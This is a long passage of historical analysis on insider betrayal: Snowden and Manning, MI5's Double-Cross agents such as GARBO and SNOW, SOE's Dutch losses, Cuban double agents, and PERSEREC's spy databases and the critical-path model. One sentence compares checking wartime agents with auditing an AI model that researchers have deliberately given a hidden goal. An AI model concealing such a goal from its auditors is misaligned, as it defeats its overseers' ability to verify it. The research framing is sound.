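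Public totals for these cases often mix three different things: what the insider opened, what the insider copied, and what the public eventually saw.

| Insider | Opened or searched | Copied or removed | Published or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | No reliable public total | More than 700,000 reports, cables and other files | Most of them, in stages from 2010 |
| Snowden | No reliable public total | About 1.5 million documents by the government's count | Less than 0.1 per cent of that count by August 2016 |
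| Schulte | No reliable public total | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | Detailed descriptions of 35 tools, with related documents and some source code, by October 2017 |
| Teixeira | Hundreds of documents, according to prosecutors | No reliable public total | More than 40 images, according to the Air Force |

Snowden's case has the largest gap between documents taken and documents published. By the government's count he took 1.5 million, of which less than 0.1 per cent, or fewer than 1,500, were published. Snowden disputes the government's total and says it includes files he only opened. The total leaves out 374,000 blank documents that he also downloaded. He says he has not given anyone the full collection. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset.

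The upper estimate of how much data Schulte stole is almost 190 times the lower one. The CIA could not narrow the range because the developers' network kept so few records. The agency believed that WikiLeaks held everything from two of the network's main stores, including material it had not published. It had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the better-protected folder containing the finished versions of all the tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the theft as a record data breach, which could lead readers to assume that all of the data became public. Schulte's sentence also covered child pornography offences, so its length does not reflect the leak alone.

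Teixeira probably disclosed more than the figure of 40 indicates. He typed out the text of secret documents for an online chat group before he began posting photographs of them. The Washington Post said it had reviewed about 300 photographs. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

### Betrayers or whistleblowers

Hardly anyone defends Walker, who sold secrets, but many people regard Manning and Snowden, who gave theirs away, as whistleblowers. American officials have tended to put all three in the same category. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the Defense Department, Herbig (2017) counts leaks as one of five types of espionage and discusses Manning and Snowden under that heading.

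Manning told her court-martial in 2013 that she wanted to start a public debate about the military and American foreign policy. One of the files she leaked was a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad in 2007, including two Reuters employees. Prosecutors answered that she had broken her oath and released far more than she could have read. The judge convicted her of most of the charges but not of aiding the enemy, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama shortened the sentence in 2017, and she left prison that May.

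The House Intelligence Committee argued that Snowden was not a whistleblower because he did not take his objections to an inspector general or to Congress. It said most of what he took had nothing to do with privacy. It also noted that his mass downloads began eight months before what he called his breaking point, the March 2013 testimony to Congress by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. He also says he would have suffered retaliation if he had complained officially. The committee answered that several rules protected him, though it conceded that the main law on complaints by intelligence staff did not explicitly forbid reprisals.

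The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics rejected the House Intelligence Committee's conclusions. A Common Dreams article (2016) called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest". The committee had not interviewed Snowden or his co-workers and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Its summary states that he never obtained the equivalent of a high school degree, but a footnote in the full report mentions an associate who claimed to have seen official records showing that he did.

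The full report also says that none of his co-workers recalled him raising concerns about the legality or morality of American intelligence work. Yet one earlier colleague remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, while a colleague in Hawaii remembered him having no qualms about the NSA's mission.

The most important fact in Snowden's favour is that the first document published from those he took revealed the mass collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise this programme, and Congress ended it in that form. But even if he reasonably believed that the public should know about the programme, that would not justify taking far more than he needed to reveal it.

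The NSA gave Snowden access because it expected him to follow its rules. That expectation was wrong whether his conduct was admirable or disgraceful, so an institution can learn from the case without deciding which it was.

The dispute does matter for preventing the next case. Financial checks might have stopped a spy like Walker, but they would have found nothing on Manning or Snowden, who were not paid. Some potential leakers might use a complaints procedure if they trusted it, but it would be irrelevant to somebody selling keys. Good motives also do not guarantee obedience. If an institution is doing something seriously wrong, a conscientious employee may be more likely to break its rules than an indifferent one.

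### Two cases from 2025

In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where Ana Montes had once worked. He worked in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might betray the agency. Prosecutors accused him of offering secrets to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. As with Montes, the first lead came from outside routine monitoring. The FBI received a tip about the offer in March, and an undercover agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government.

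The other case involved Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers in Virginia who worked for a contractor that provided software to dozens of federal agencies. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included breaking into State Department computer systems. The contractor dismissed them during an online meeting in February 2025. Prosecutors allege that it had cut off Sohaib's access but overlooked Muneeb's account, and that within about an hour Muneeb deleted roughly 96 databases of government information.

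## Double agents in the Second World War, checked against both sides' records

Historians can check both sides' accounts of German spies in wartime Britain, because the Allies captured many German records and Britain has released many of its own. When each side believed an agent was its own, historians can work out which side was right. Researchers can similarly check an audit of an AI model if they planted a hidden goal in the model themselves. By contrast, nobody outside Moscow knows which of the US Navy's messages the KGB read with the keys John Walker gave it.

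Most of these spies worked for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, caught them and used many of them to send false information back to Germany, an operation called the Double-Cross System. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the agents' messages. In 1945 he wrote a secret report on the operation, which the government later let him publish as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). He claimed that for most of the war "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He was judging his own side's work, but others can now check his claim.

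### How MI5 checked an agent

A captured spy could expect prison or execution if he refused to help, so his promise to change sides was weak evidence that he meant it. MI5 began by interrogating him about his whole life, his training and his journey, and compared his answers with those of other captured agents. Masterman gives the example of a spy who claims to have escaped through France and Spain. Real escapers had crossed a certain small river on foot by a bridge, but when the interrogator asks about the ferry there, the spy describes the ferryman.

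MI5 then took over his communications. A spy might have agreed on a signal with the Germans, such as an odd way of writing the date, to show that he was under British control. His case officer therefore changed small details of wording in case they contained one. Every message needed written approval through the Twenty Committee, which included representatives of the armed services. If the Germans asked about a factory, MI5 sent the agent or a substitute to look at it, so that the answer included what a real spy would have seen.

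With this much control, MI5 could use agents who were not loyal. A parachutist code-named SUMMER agreed to cooperate after his capture in September 1940. The following January he half-strangled his guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, hoping to paddle to Europe, but the motorcycle broke down. His friend TATE, who had landed soon after him, stayed in radio contact with Hamburg until May 1945. When TATE fell ill in 1941, an MI5 operator took over, imitating his touch on the Morse key, and MI5 never let TATE transmit again. MI5 still valued willing agents, because the Germans sometimes asked things only the agent would know, as when they asked one man about his late grandmother's estate.

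The best check came from codebreaking. By the end of 1941 Bletchley Park could read the Abwehr's main hand cipher and its version of Enigma. MI5 could then see when an Abwehr station forwarded an agent's report to Berlin and what officers there thought of it. Masterman refers only to "secret sources", because the codebreaking was still secret when his book came out.

The decrypts let MI5 check on an agent without relying on his word. If he had managed to warn the Germans, he couldn't stop them from discussing the warning by radio. The decrypts did not cover everything, since Abwehr officers also talked face to face and sent papers by courier.

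### Juan Pujol (GARBO)

Juan Pujol, a Catalan businessman, disliked both fascism and communism. He offered to spy for Britain in January 1941, but British officials turned him down, so he decided to make himself more useful by first becoming a German spy. The Abwehr in Madrid accepted him, gave him secret ink, money and a list of questions, and believed he left for England in July.

He went to Lisbon instead, and for nine months wrote reports as if from England, where he had never been. He worked from a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable, and invented three sub-agents. He could not convert pence into shillings, so their expenses made little sense. MI5's *Agent GARBO* quotes his report that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", but the Germans did not notice his mistakes.

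In early 1942 decrypts showed the Germans making elaborate preparations to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta, which did not exist. The British heard about Pujol at around the same time, and later established that he had invented the convoy.

This was much better evidence of his loyalty than anything he could say. A German agent sent to penetrate MI5 might also have claimed that he had been fooling the Abwehr for months. But the Germans did not know that Britain was reading their messages, so they had no reason to stage a useless hunt for a convoy to support his story.

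Pujol reached London in April 1942. According to Spartacus Educational's *Juan Pujol (GARBO)*, Desmond Bristow of MI6 translated his old messages, questioned him for eight days and decided that he was genuine. MI5 named him GARBO and gave his case to Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking officer. Pujol and Harris expanded the network of imaginary agents, who had the advantage that they could not change sides. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* describes the network as sending reports from Britain, North Africa and Canada.

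Pujol's invented agents needed careful management. One of them supposedly lived in Liverpool, where he was bound to notice ships gathering for the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Harris and Pujol gave him a long illness and then had him die. MI5 put an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. Pujol also posted an accurate warning of the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived too late to be useful. The Germans were impressed by his information and regretted only the delay.

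By 1944 Pujol had a long record of apparently good reporting, and MI5 used it to protect the Normandy landings. The Allies wanted Germany to expect the main attack near Calais, so they invented an army group in south-east England. Pujol and other agents reported its units over several months, and the Allies supported these reports with false radio traffic.

On 9 June, three days after the landings, Pujol reported that none of this army group had taken part, and concluded in his report that Normandy was a diversion and the real attack would come at Calais. He also reported that there had been 75 divisions in Britain before the landings, when there had been about 50. On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that his network's reports in the past week had been "confirmed without exception". According to Masterman, about seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near Calais for another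 fortnight.

There is good evidence that the Germans believed in the invented armies. The Allies captured a German map from May 1944 that showed them, and in June the Japanese military attaché in Berlin reported that a separate army group was expected to land around Calais. It is less certain how much Pujol contributed to this belief. Calais was the shortest crossing, so German commanders had their own reasons to expect an attack there, and Masterman himself calls the agents only one channel among several. But the Germans did not blame Pujol when the attack never came. The Independent reported that Hitler awarded him the Iron Cross in July 1944.

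MI5 had more trouble with Pujol's wife than with Pujol. She had helped him start the deception, but in London MI5 shut her out of it. The National Archives describes her increasingly erratic behaviour, which included telling Harris over dinner that she had a plan to blackmail the Germans. In 1943, homesick, she threatened to go to the Spanish embassy, which could have destroyed the case. MI5 stopped her by pretending to have arrested her husband because of what she had said.

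### Arthur Owens (SNOW)

Arthur Owens, an electrical engineer, travelled to Germany on business in the 1930s and brought back technical information for the Admiralty. In 1936 he began working for MI6. Later that year the British intercepted a letter he had sent to an Abwehr address in Hamburg. Before anyone confronted him, he said he had joined the German service to penetrate it for Britain. In 1945 Masterman was still unsure how far to believe this.

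Police arrested Owens when war broke out. He revealed where he had hidden his German radio, and MI5 had him transmit from his cell in Wandsworth Prison. This was the start of the Double-Cross System. Owens, now codenamed SNOW, led MI5 to at least three other German agents, and his German code helped British codebreakers read other Abwehr messages. These results were valuable whatever his motives.

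In May 1940 MI5 sent Owens by trawler to meet his German controller, Nikolaus Ritter, in the North Sea. BISCUIT, a former petty criminal turned MI5 informer, went with him, posing as his recruit. On the way, BISCUIT decided from Owens's talk that Owens was really working for Germany. Owens seems to have thought the same about BISCUIT. Afraid that BISCUIT would expose him to Ritter, Owens tried to convince him that he was loyal to the Germans, which made BISCUIT more certain that Owens was a traitor. BISCUIT had the trawler turn round. MI5 searched Owens and found papers about MI5 that he should not have had, apparently from an associate who hoped to sell them to the Germans. MI5 eventually gave Owens the benefit of the doubt.

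The case collapsed after Owens met Ritter in Lisbon in early 1941. Owens said Ritter had accused him of working for the British and that he had admitted everything. But the Germans then gave Owens £10,000. They also took his companion, an MI5 agent called CELERY, to Germany for three weeks, interrogated him hard and let him go. Owens said he had warned CELERY of danger, which CELERY denied.

Masterman thought it most likely that Ritter had discovered nothing and that Owens had invented the confession because his double life was becoming too much for him. Owens's network had sent money to TATE, so a full confession would have made the Germans suspect TATE. Yet in July they arranged for TATE to receive £20,000, which supports the view that Ritter had discovered nothing. Alternatively, Owens may have confessed and Ritter may have kept it quiet to protect his own career.

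Neither explanation settles whether Owens was loyal to Britain. MI5 could control what he transmitted from London, but it had no reliable way to learn what he said in Lisbon. It locked him up for most of the rest of the war, and he did not change his story. Biographers who have used the released files still disagree about him.

### Whether Britain controlled German espionage

Masterman limited his claim to spies in Britain between the fall of France in 1940, when travel from the Continent became difficult, and the Allied return to France in 1944. He listed five other sources of German information, including aerial photographs and prisoners of war.

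MI5 took a long time to believe that it had caught every German spy. One of its agents, HITTITE, was told to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London, where a German contact would approach him. This suggested that Germany had people in London whom MI5 had not found. Masterman later thought that MI5 had wasted opportunities because it feared that unknown spies would contradict its lies.

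The way the Germans used their agents gradually reassured MI5 that it controlled the important ones. They had one double agent, SNOW, look after another, SUMMER. They told a third, TRICYCLE, the name of their best and most secret agent in Britain, who turned out to be GIRAFFE, a Czech already working under British control. To get £20,000 to TATE, they paid dollars to TRICYCLE, who claimed to know a rich man in London willing to exchange pounds for them. The Germans could have chosen anyone in Britain to collect the pounds. If they had had a better agent at large than TATE, they would probably have used him.

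The British knew of one agent who had escaped capture, a parachutist known as Ter Braak. He lodged in Cambridge for about five months from November 1940. He apparently never contacted Germany, ran out of money and killed himself in an air raid shelter. The British learned of him only when his body was found there on 1 April 1941. His identity card contained five serious errors, but nobody had caught him by checking it. German records examined after the war confirmed that he was the only Abwehr agent in Britain whom MI5 had missed.

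Germany also had sources that MI5 did not control. Spanish diplomats and journalists collected information in London. A man in Lisbon code-named OSTRO invented British agents, as Pujol had done, but his motive was money, and he sold their reports to the Abwehr. The Germans believed him. In 1944, when MI5's agents were sending false reports about where flying bombs had landed, the British had to plot OSTRO's invented reports on a map and adjust their agents' reports to allow for them.

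With those exceptions, Masterman's claim about agents in Britain holds up well. The number of double agents is easily exaggerated. MI5 now says it turned 120 German agents, but according to Masterman it had files on about 120, and many of those cases never developed.

### Why the Germans kept trusting their agents

Abwehr officers recruited and ran their own agents, and their reputations and probably their incomes depended on those agents. If Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him was usually his chief defender. The Germans rarely recruited the promising candidates MI5 steered towards them, but they kept trusting mediocre agents they had found themselves.

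Some Abwehr officers had personal interests to protect as well as their reputations. Officials kept a share of the dollars meant for TRICYCLE. After the war the British obtained evidence that some officials had deliberately ignored suspicions about their agents. They preferred a disloyal agent to none, because without agents they might lose a comfortable post in a neutral city.

An agent's mistakes also usually had an innocent explanation. In 1942 several of MI5's agents reported preparations to invade Norway, and no invasion came. An honest spy would have seen the same troops training in Scotland and made the same mistake. The Germans could reasonably conclude that the British had fooled their agent, so a false report of this kind gave them almost no evidence about his loyalty. MI5 once made deliberate, glaring mistakes with one agent so that the Germans would realise he was under British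 control and trust the others more, but the Germans went on trusting him.

Masterman admits that British case officers could also become too attached to their agents. MI5 tried to limit this by leaving major decisions to the heads of the section. He thought the integrity of British officers was one reason Britain did better than Germany. It may have been, but the decrypts are a more convincing explanation, because they let an overconfident British officer read what Berlin was writing about his agent, while his German counterpart had nothing similar.

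The Germans came close to getting an independent source. Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr officer who had helped to recruit TRICYCLE, began working for the British in 1943 under the name ARTIST. He gave them details of German agents in Britain, including enough to catch GARBO. This alarmed MI5, because if it did not arrest those agents, Jebsen would realise that it already controlled them. In May 1944 the Germans tricked him into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany for interrogation. MI5 closed down TRICYCLE's network and waited to see whether its other double-agent operations would survive. As far as anyone knows, Jebsen did not give them away. He disappeared from a concentration camp in 1945.

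### The Dutch radio deception

While MI5 was deceiving the Abwehr, the Abwehr was deceiving the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that sent agents into occupied Europe to organise sabotage and resistance. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested one of SOE's radio operators, Huub Lauwers, in The Hague, and Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr made him keep transmitting.

SOE had prepared for the capture of its operators by giving each one a security check, a deliberate mistake to make at a fixed point in every message. If the mistake was missing, London was supposed to suspect that the Germans had caught him. Lauwers left it out and expected London to understand, but London replied as usual and told him to prepare for another agent. The Germans were waiting when the agent landed.

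The Germans repeated this for more than a year. Captured agents brought their own radios and codes, so the Germans could operate more and more links to London, and each seemed to confirm the others. SOE believed it was building a secret army in the Netherlands. The Germans captured about 50 agents in all and killed most of them.

Genuine operators sometimes forgot their security checks, and bad reception garbled messages, so a missing check did not prove that an agent had been captured. But SOE kept explaining away the omissions without finding another way to test whether its agents were free. Leo Marks, who ran its codes office, wrote decades later that he had become suspicious because the Dutch agents almost never made coding mistakes. Agents elsewhere, working in fear and bad light, made many. He could not persuade the people running the operation to stop it.

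In August 1943 two of the prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped, and in November they reached Switzerland and told the Allies what had happened. Giskes used one of his captured radios to tell London, falsely, that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo. When they got to England, the British locked them up for a time. SOE needed a source independent of the captured radios, and the two men provided one, but SOE judged them partly by a message sent over one of those radios. Giskes ended the operation on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, unencrypted message.

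After the war many Dutch people suspected a traitor in London or a British plot to sacrifice the agents. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry found no evidence of either and blamed serious mistakes. SOE's Dutch section had an incentive to dismiss the warnings, much like that of the Abwehr officers in Lisbon, because accepting them would have meant admitting that its network did not exist.

### Cuba's double agents

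The CIA made a similar mistake in peacetime, and it lasted much longer. On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, who had worked in Cuban intelligence since he was 15, drove from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and defected. He told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been working for Fidel Castro.

Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst, later put the number of double agents at about four dozen. MercoPress (2012) reports his claim that Castro ran them personally and preferred impressionable teenagers without a university education. The agents came from Cuba and elsewhere.

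A month after the defection, Cuban television began a series called "The CIA War Against Cuba". The first programme named dozens of American diplomats as CIA officers, and the next two introduced some of the double agents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*. Time reported that the series was still running six weeks later.

Aspillaga had a reason to make his information sound important, and Cuba had a reason to boast. But they were enemies by then, and they agreed that Cuba had deceived the CIA on a large scale. The exact number of double agents is less certain, because historians cannot check it against Cuban files as they can check Masterman's account against German ones.

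If nearly all the CIA's agents in Cuba were false, comparing their reports would not have exposed them, because Cuban intelligence could make the reports agree. SOE had the same problem with its Dutch radios. The CIA gave polygraph tests to some of its agents in Cuba, and several reportedly passed.

A defector can reveal only what he knows. Ana Montes and Victor Manuel Rocha, the two Americans mentioned earlier, were already spying for Cuba when Aspillaga reached Vienna. Montes went undetected for another 14 years and Rocha for another 36.

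### Moscow's doubts about its British spies

A service that cannot independently check its agents can also distrust loyal ones. During the war the Soviet Union had five important British spies, whom it had recruited after they studied at Cambridge. They included Kim Philby in MI6 and Anthony Blunt in MI5, who told Moscow about the Double-Cross System. In October 1943 Moscow told its London station that the five were probably under British control. British intelligence had knowingly hired men with Communist pasts, and it had no important spies in the Soviet Union for Philby to report, but Moscow's analysts could not believe either fact. The five had given Moscow thousands of genuine documents, but it knew that a double agent might do the same to win its trust. It regained confidence in them the following year.

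MI5 was able to settle such doubts about Pujol because it was secretly reading his German employers' messages. Few employers have such a source. Without the decrypts, the British would have had to rely mainly on Pujol's own account and on Bristow's opinion of him after eight days of questioning.

The decrypts also covered only one enemy. Bristow reported his favourable opinion of Pujol to Philby, his superior in MI6. Britain was not reading Moscow's messages to its London station at the time, so it had no comparable way to check Philby. After the war, American and British codebreakers deciphered some wartime Soviet messages, which in 1951 helped identify another of the five, the diplomat Donald Maclean. Philby learned of the investigation through his job and helped warn Maclean, who escaped to Moscow.

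## Case databases on who betrays and how it develops

Employers who cannot read an opponent's messages, as MI5 could, have collected past cases of betrayal and looked for what the betrayers had in common. One of the longest-running collections is the espionage database of the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The US Defense Department set up the center in 1986 because of John Walker's spy ring.

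### The American espionage database

PERSEREC's database covers American citizens convicted of spying or trying to spy. It also includes people who were not convicted of espionage despite clear evidence, because they defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Most of the information comes from press reports and books. Coders turn it into variables such as age, job, motive and security clearance.

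The centre's first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, and *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173. Herbig's 2017 report covers 209, with cases up to 2015. Some of the additions were older cases. In 1983, for example, Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student who became a government lawyer, but the American authorities did not make the charges against her public until 2013.

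The 2017 report divides the 209 people into three groups according to when they began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| In the armed forces | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Held no clearance while spying | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money as the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
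| Divided loyalties as the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Caught before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Received no payment, where this is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |

The 1980s look unusual because many young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. Herbig and Wiskoff called the period the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". Since 1990 the typical offender has been a middle-aged civilian. Money is still the most common main motive, but divided loyalties, meaning putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, are now almost as common.

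Spying has usually paid badly. Only four people in the database made a million dollars or more: Walker, Aldrich Ames, the CIA translator Larry Wu-Tai Chin and the Army sergeant Clyde Conrad. All four began spying before 1990. Many of the unpaid spies were caught too early to collect anything, while others wanted no money.

Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, though only narrowly in the first. Foreign intelligence services brought in 79 per cent of the recruits in the first period and 59 per cent in the last, and friends or relatives brought in the rest. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer in prison for spying for Russia, recruited his 22-year-old son Nathan during visits in 2006. He sent Nathan abroad to collect $47,000 from the Russians, who wanted to know how the FBI had caught Harold.

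Nathan was one of 62 people in the database who had no clearance. The most common way around this was to have an accomplice with access, as 21 of them did. Ten relied on memory. After he retired, Robert Hoffman, who had worked on submarine surveillance in the Navy, wrote down secrets he remembered and left them in a hollow at the base of a tree for FBI agents he thought were Russians. A court sentenced him to 30 years.

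### Which of the changes are real

Some of the changes in the table reflect what PERSEREC counts. About 95 per cent of the people in the first two groups had committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means giving a foreign government controlled national security information, usually classified. In the last group 78 per cent had, and the rest included leakers, exporters of restricted technology and unregistered agents of foreign governments. Some of these offences don't require access to classified material, so including more of them raises the share of people without a clearance.

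According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the number of public espionage cases tripled in the 1980s partly because the government had changed its policy on prosecuting spies and Congress had passed laws that made trials easier. Before that, an agency might have quietly dismissed a spy instead of seeking a prosecution, which would have kept the case out of the database.

Herbig describes the fall in long betrayals, from 37 per cent of the first group to 18 per cent of the last, as heartening. The fall may mostly reflect when she stopped counting. The FBI has had half a century to find people who began in the 1960s, but anyone who began in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015 is missing from the last group, so that group lacks the long cases. Victor Manuel Rocha's four decades of spying for Cuba, for example, came to light only in 2023. If PERSEREC adds him, an earlier group will gain a long case that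 nobody could have counted in 2015.

The groups are also so small that a few new cases can change the percentages. In 2008 Herbig had 37 people who had begun spying since 1990, and reported that 81 per cent of them had received no payment. The 2017 report has 67 people in that group, and 68 per cent of those whose payment is known received none. The shift towards older civilians is harder to dismiss, because it is large and appears in both reports.

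### What spies have in common with everyone else

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of the known spies had shown at least one of the problems that American security officials look for when deciding on clearances. In the 2008 report, 57 of the 173 people had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a new relationship, in the six to eight months before they tried to spy.

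Many loyal people also divorce, lose a parent or fall in love in any given year. Herbig and Wiskoff warn that the problems officials look for are too common among staff with clearances to predict espionage. The database leaves out loyal employees who had the same experiences, so it can't be used to calculate the odds that a particular employee will betray.

Herbig's figures on sex show how much a comparison group can change the interpretation of data on offenders. Men were 91 per cent of the offenders who began after 1990, but she also reports that men held four times as many of the government and military jobs with access to secrets as women did. If men and women in those jobs were equally likely to spy, we would expect about 80 per cent of the offenders to be men, so the difference between the sexes is much smaller than the 91 per cent figure alone suggests.

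In a later PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking information or other resources from the Defense Department between 1985 and 2017. They collected data on 392 variables and concluded that these people had no common demographic profile. But they found common kinds of behaviour before arrest, and argued that the department could have intervened at those points.

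### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers made the best-known attempt to describe such behaviour as a sequence in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015. Their "critical path" starts with predispositions that people bring to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or friends among the employer's adversaries. Stress at work, at home or over money then makes the predispositions harder to control. The employee begins to behave in ways that worry colleagues, such as arguing, missing work or breaking security rules. Finally, the employer responds badly, either ignoring the behaviour or dealing with it so harshly that the employee wants revenge.

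In this model, risk grows as the problems accumulate, roughly in that order. Very few employees go through every stage, and a good manager can still stop someone from going further. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, told an interviewer that he did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother died suddenly.

Shaw and Sellers built the model from individual cases and from earlier studies of people who were caught. In one of these studies, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol. In another, 78 per cent of the insiders had a bad experience at work before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over information. The second figure covers a longer period, which helps explain why it is higher. In both figures, "bad experience" includes a poor performance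 review, so a large share of loyal employees would probably qualify too.

The last stage is the hardest to test. If an insider did serious damage, the employer must have failed to stop it, and almost any failure can count as a bad response. Shaw and Sellers illustrate the model with Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780, with Chelsea Manning, and with Aaron Alexis, who carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. In all three the bad response was mainly inaction, which an analyst who works backwards from a betrayal will nearly always find.

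### Nicholson on the critical path

Harold Nicholson had been a CIA station chief and trained the agency's new officers. He began selling secrets to the Russians in June 1994 and gave them the names and assignments of all the trainees he had worked with. He blamed a bitter and expensive divorce, the sort of stress the model describes. Shaw and Sellers list him among the spies pushed into it partly by money troubles.

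The other stages fit Nicholson's case less well. Herbig mentions no drinking, earlier rule-breaking or suspicious friends. The only signs Herbig mentions are a bad result on a routine polygraph in October 1995 and the travel and finances that investigators then examined. These signs came after he had started spying, so they could help catch him but could not have warned the CIA beforehand. The agency also did not respond badly to the polygraph. The result led to surveillance, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later.

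A full biography of Nicholson might supply the missing predispositions. But that is also a weakness of the model, because a biographer who looked hard enough could find something that qualifies in most adults' pasts.

### Whether the model can predict

In 2015, Shaw and Sellers wrote that the science was "in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who would do harm was not well established. They proposed giving people points for each problem and testing whether the scores meant anything.

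The model's developers have since tried this in a pilot study. Employees they regarded as known to be good scored 14.8 on average, people referred for investigation scored 27.0, and known offenders from old files scored 51.7. The differences are in the right direction. However, investigators dig up a great deal about known offenders, which gives the scorer more to count, while an ordinary employee's file may omit a drinking problem or a debt. A better test would score people before anyone knows how they will turn out. In 2022 the developers said that such studies were still needed. They also accepted that some insiders, such as Ana Montes, give few signs. In 2015, Shaw and Sellers had used her travels and her behaviour at work to illustrate the warning signs.

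Organisations are already adopting the model before the results are in. By 2022 the developers had trained more than 500 people to use it, and Fordham University's Critical Pathway to Insider Risk Conference advertised a certification course for November 2026. The developers earn money from such training, which is a reason to want independent tests. In the meantime, the model is useful as a list of questions to ask about an employee who has already caused concern, which was the main use Shaw and Sellers intended.

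### Interviews, computer crimes and workplace fraud

Project Slammer, run by American intelligence agencies, studied fewer people in much more depth. From the 1980s its researchers interviewed spies in prison, gave them psychological tests and talked to people who had known them. An interim report in 1990 described spies who thought they were special, saw no easier way out of their difficulties and did not consider themselves bad people. Many felt that security rules did not really apply to them.

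Unlike a database compiled from newspapers, interviews can show how a betrayal looked to the person committing it. But Herbig warns that spies tend to see their past intentions generously once they have been caught.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have concentrated on insiders who misuse computers. They worked with the US Secret Service to study cases in banks and critical infrastructure, and *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) extended the work to government. Shaw and Sellers report some of the results for banks and other financial firms. In 31 per cent of the attacks, someone else had specific information about what the insider was planning or doing. In 64 per cent of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks, that person was a co-worker. What colleagues know is a more promising warning sign than a divorce, because loyal employees do not usually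 talk about plans to sabotage the network.

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised companies on security, collected cases from public and private employers. Its *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of the cases involving computers into five kinds: helping outsiders break into a network, removing confidential information, looking up records or corrupting procedures without permission, sabotaging systems, and committing fraud. The collection is useful for planning defences, but an average across all five kinds doesn't describe a typical insider, because a clerk who looks up a neighbour's file has little in common with a saboteur.

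The largest collection of cases, on fraud at work, comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which regularly asks its members about the largest case they have recently investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 frauds in 138 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before discovery. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and about half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits found 14 per cent and external audits 3 per cent.

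Routine checks look more effective in these figures than in the famous spy cases, since internal audits and management reviews together found roughly a quarter of the frauds. Fraud is easier to notice than espionage, because stolen money is missing from an account while a copied document is still in its drawer. But these figures, too, leave out frauds that nobody discovered, along with any that the employer handled without calling in an examiner. Small thefts are probably underrepresented, because the members describe their largest case.

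PERSEREC's figures on detection are harder to use. Tips account for 22 per cent of the known methods in the group since 1990, and surveillance for 36 per cent. But the FBI usually has a reason to suspect someone before it starts surveillance, and the database counts every method mentioned in a case without separating the first lead from what followed. Officials also conceal how they caught people, and Herbig notes that some published accounts may be deliberately misleading.

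### When insiders decided to betray

All these collections suggest that most known betrayers did not join in order to betray. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy, though they did not give a number. A 2013 CPNI study of more than 120 British cases found that 6 per cent of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access. Another 15 per cent acted after an outsider had recruited or exploited them, and 76 per cent acted on their own initiative after they had joined. *Insider Threat Study*, by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, found that the insiders in the American financial frauds it examined had worked for their employers for more than five years on average before they began.

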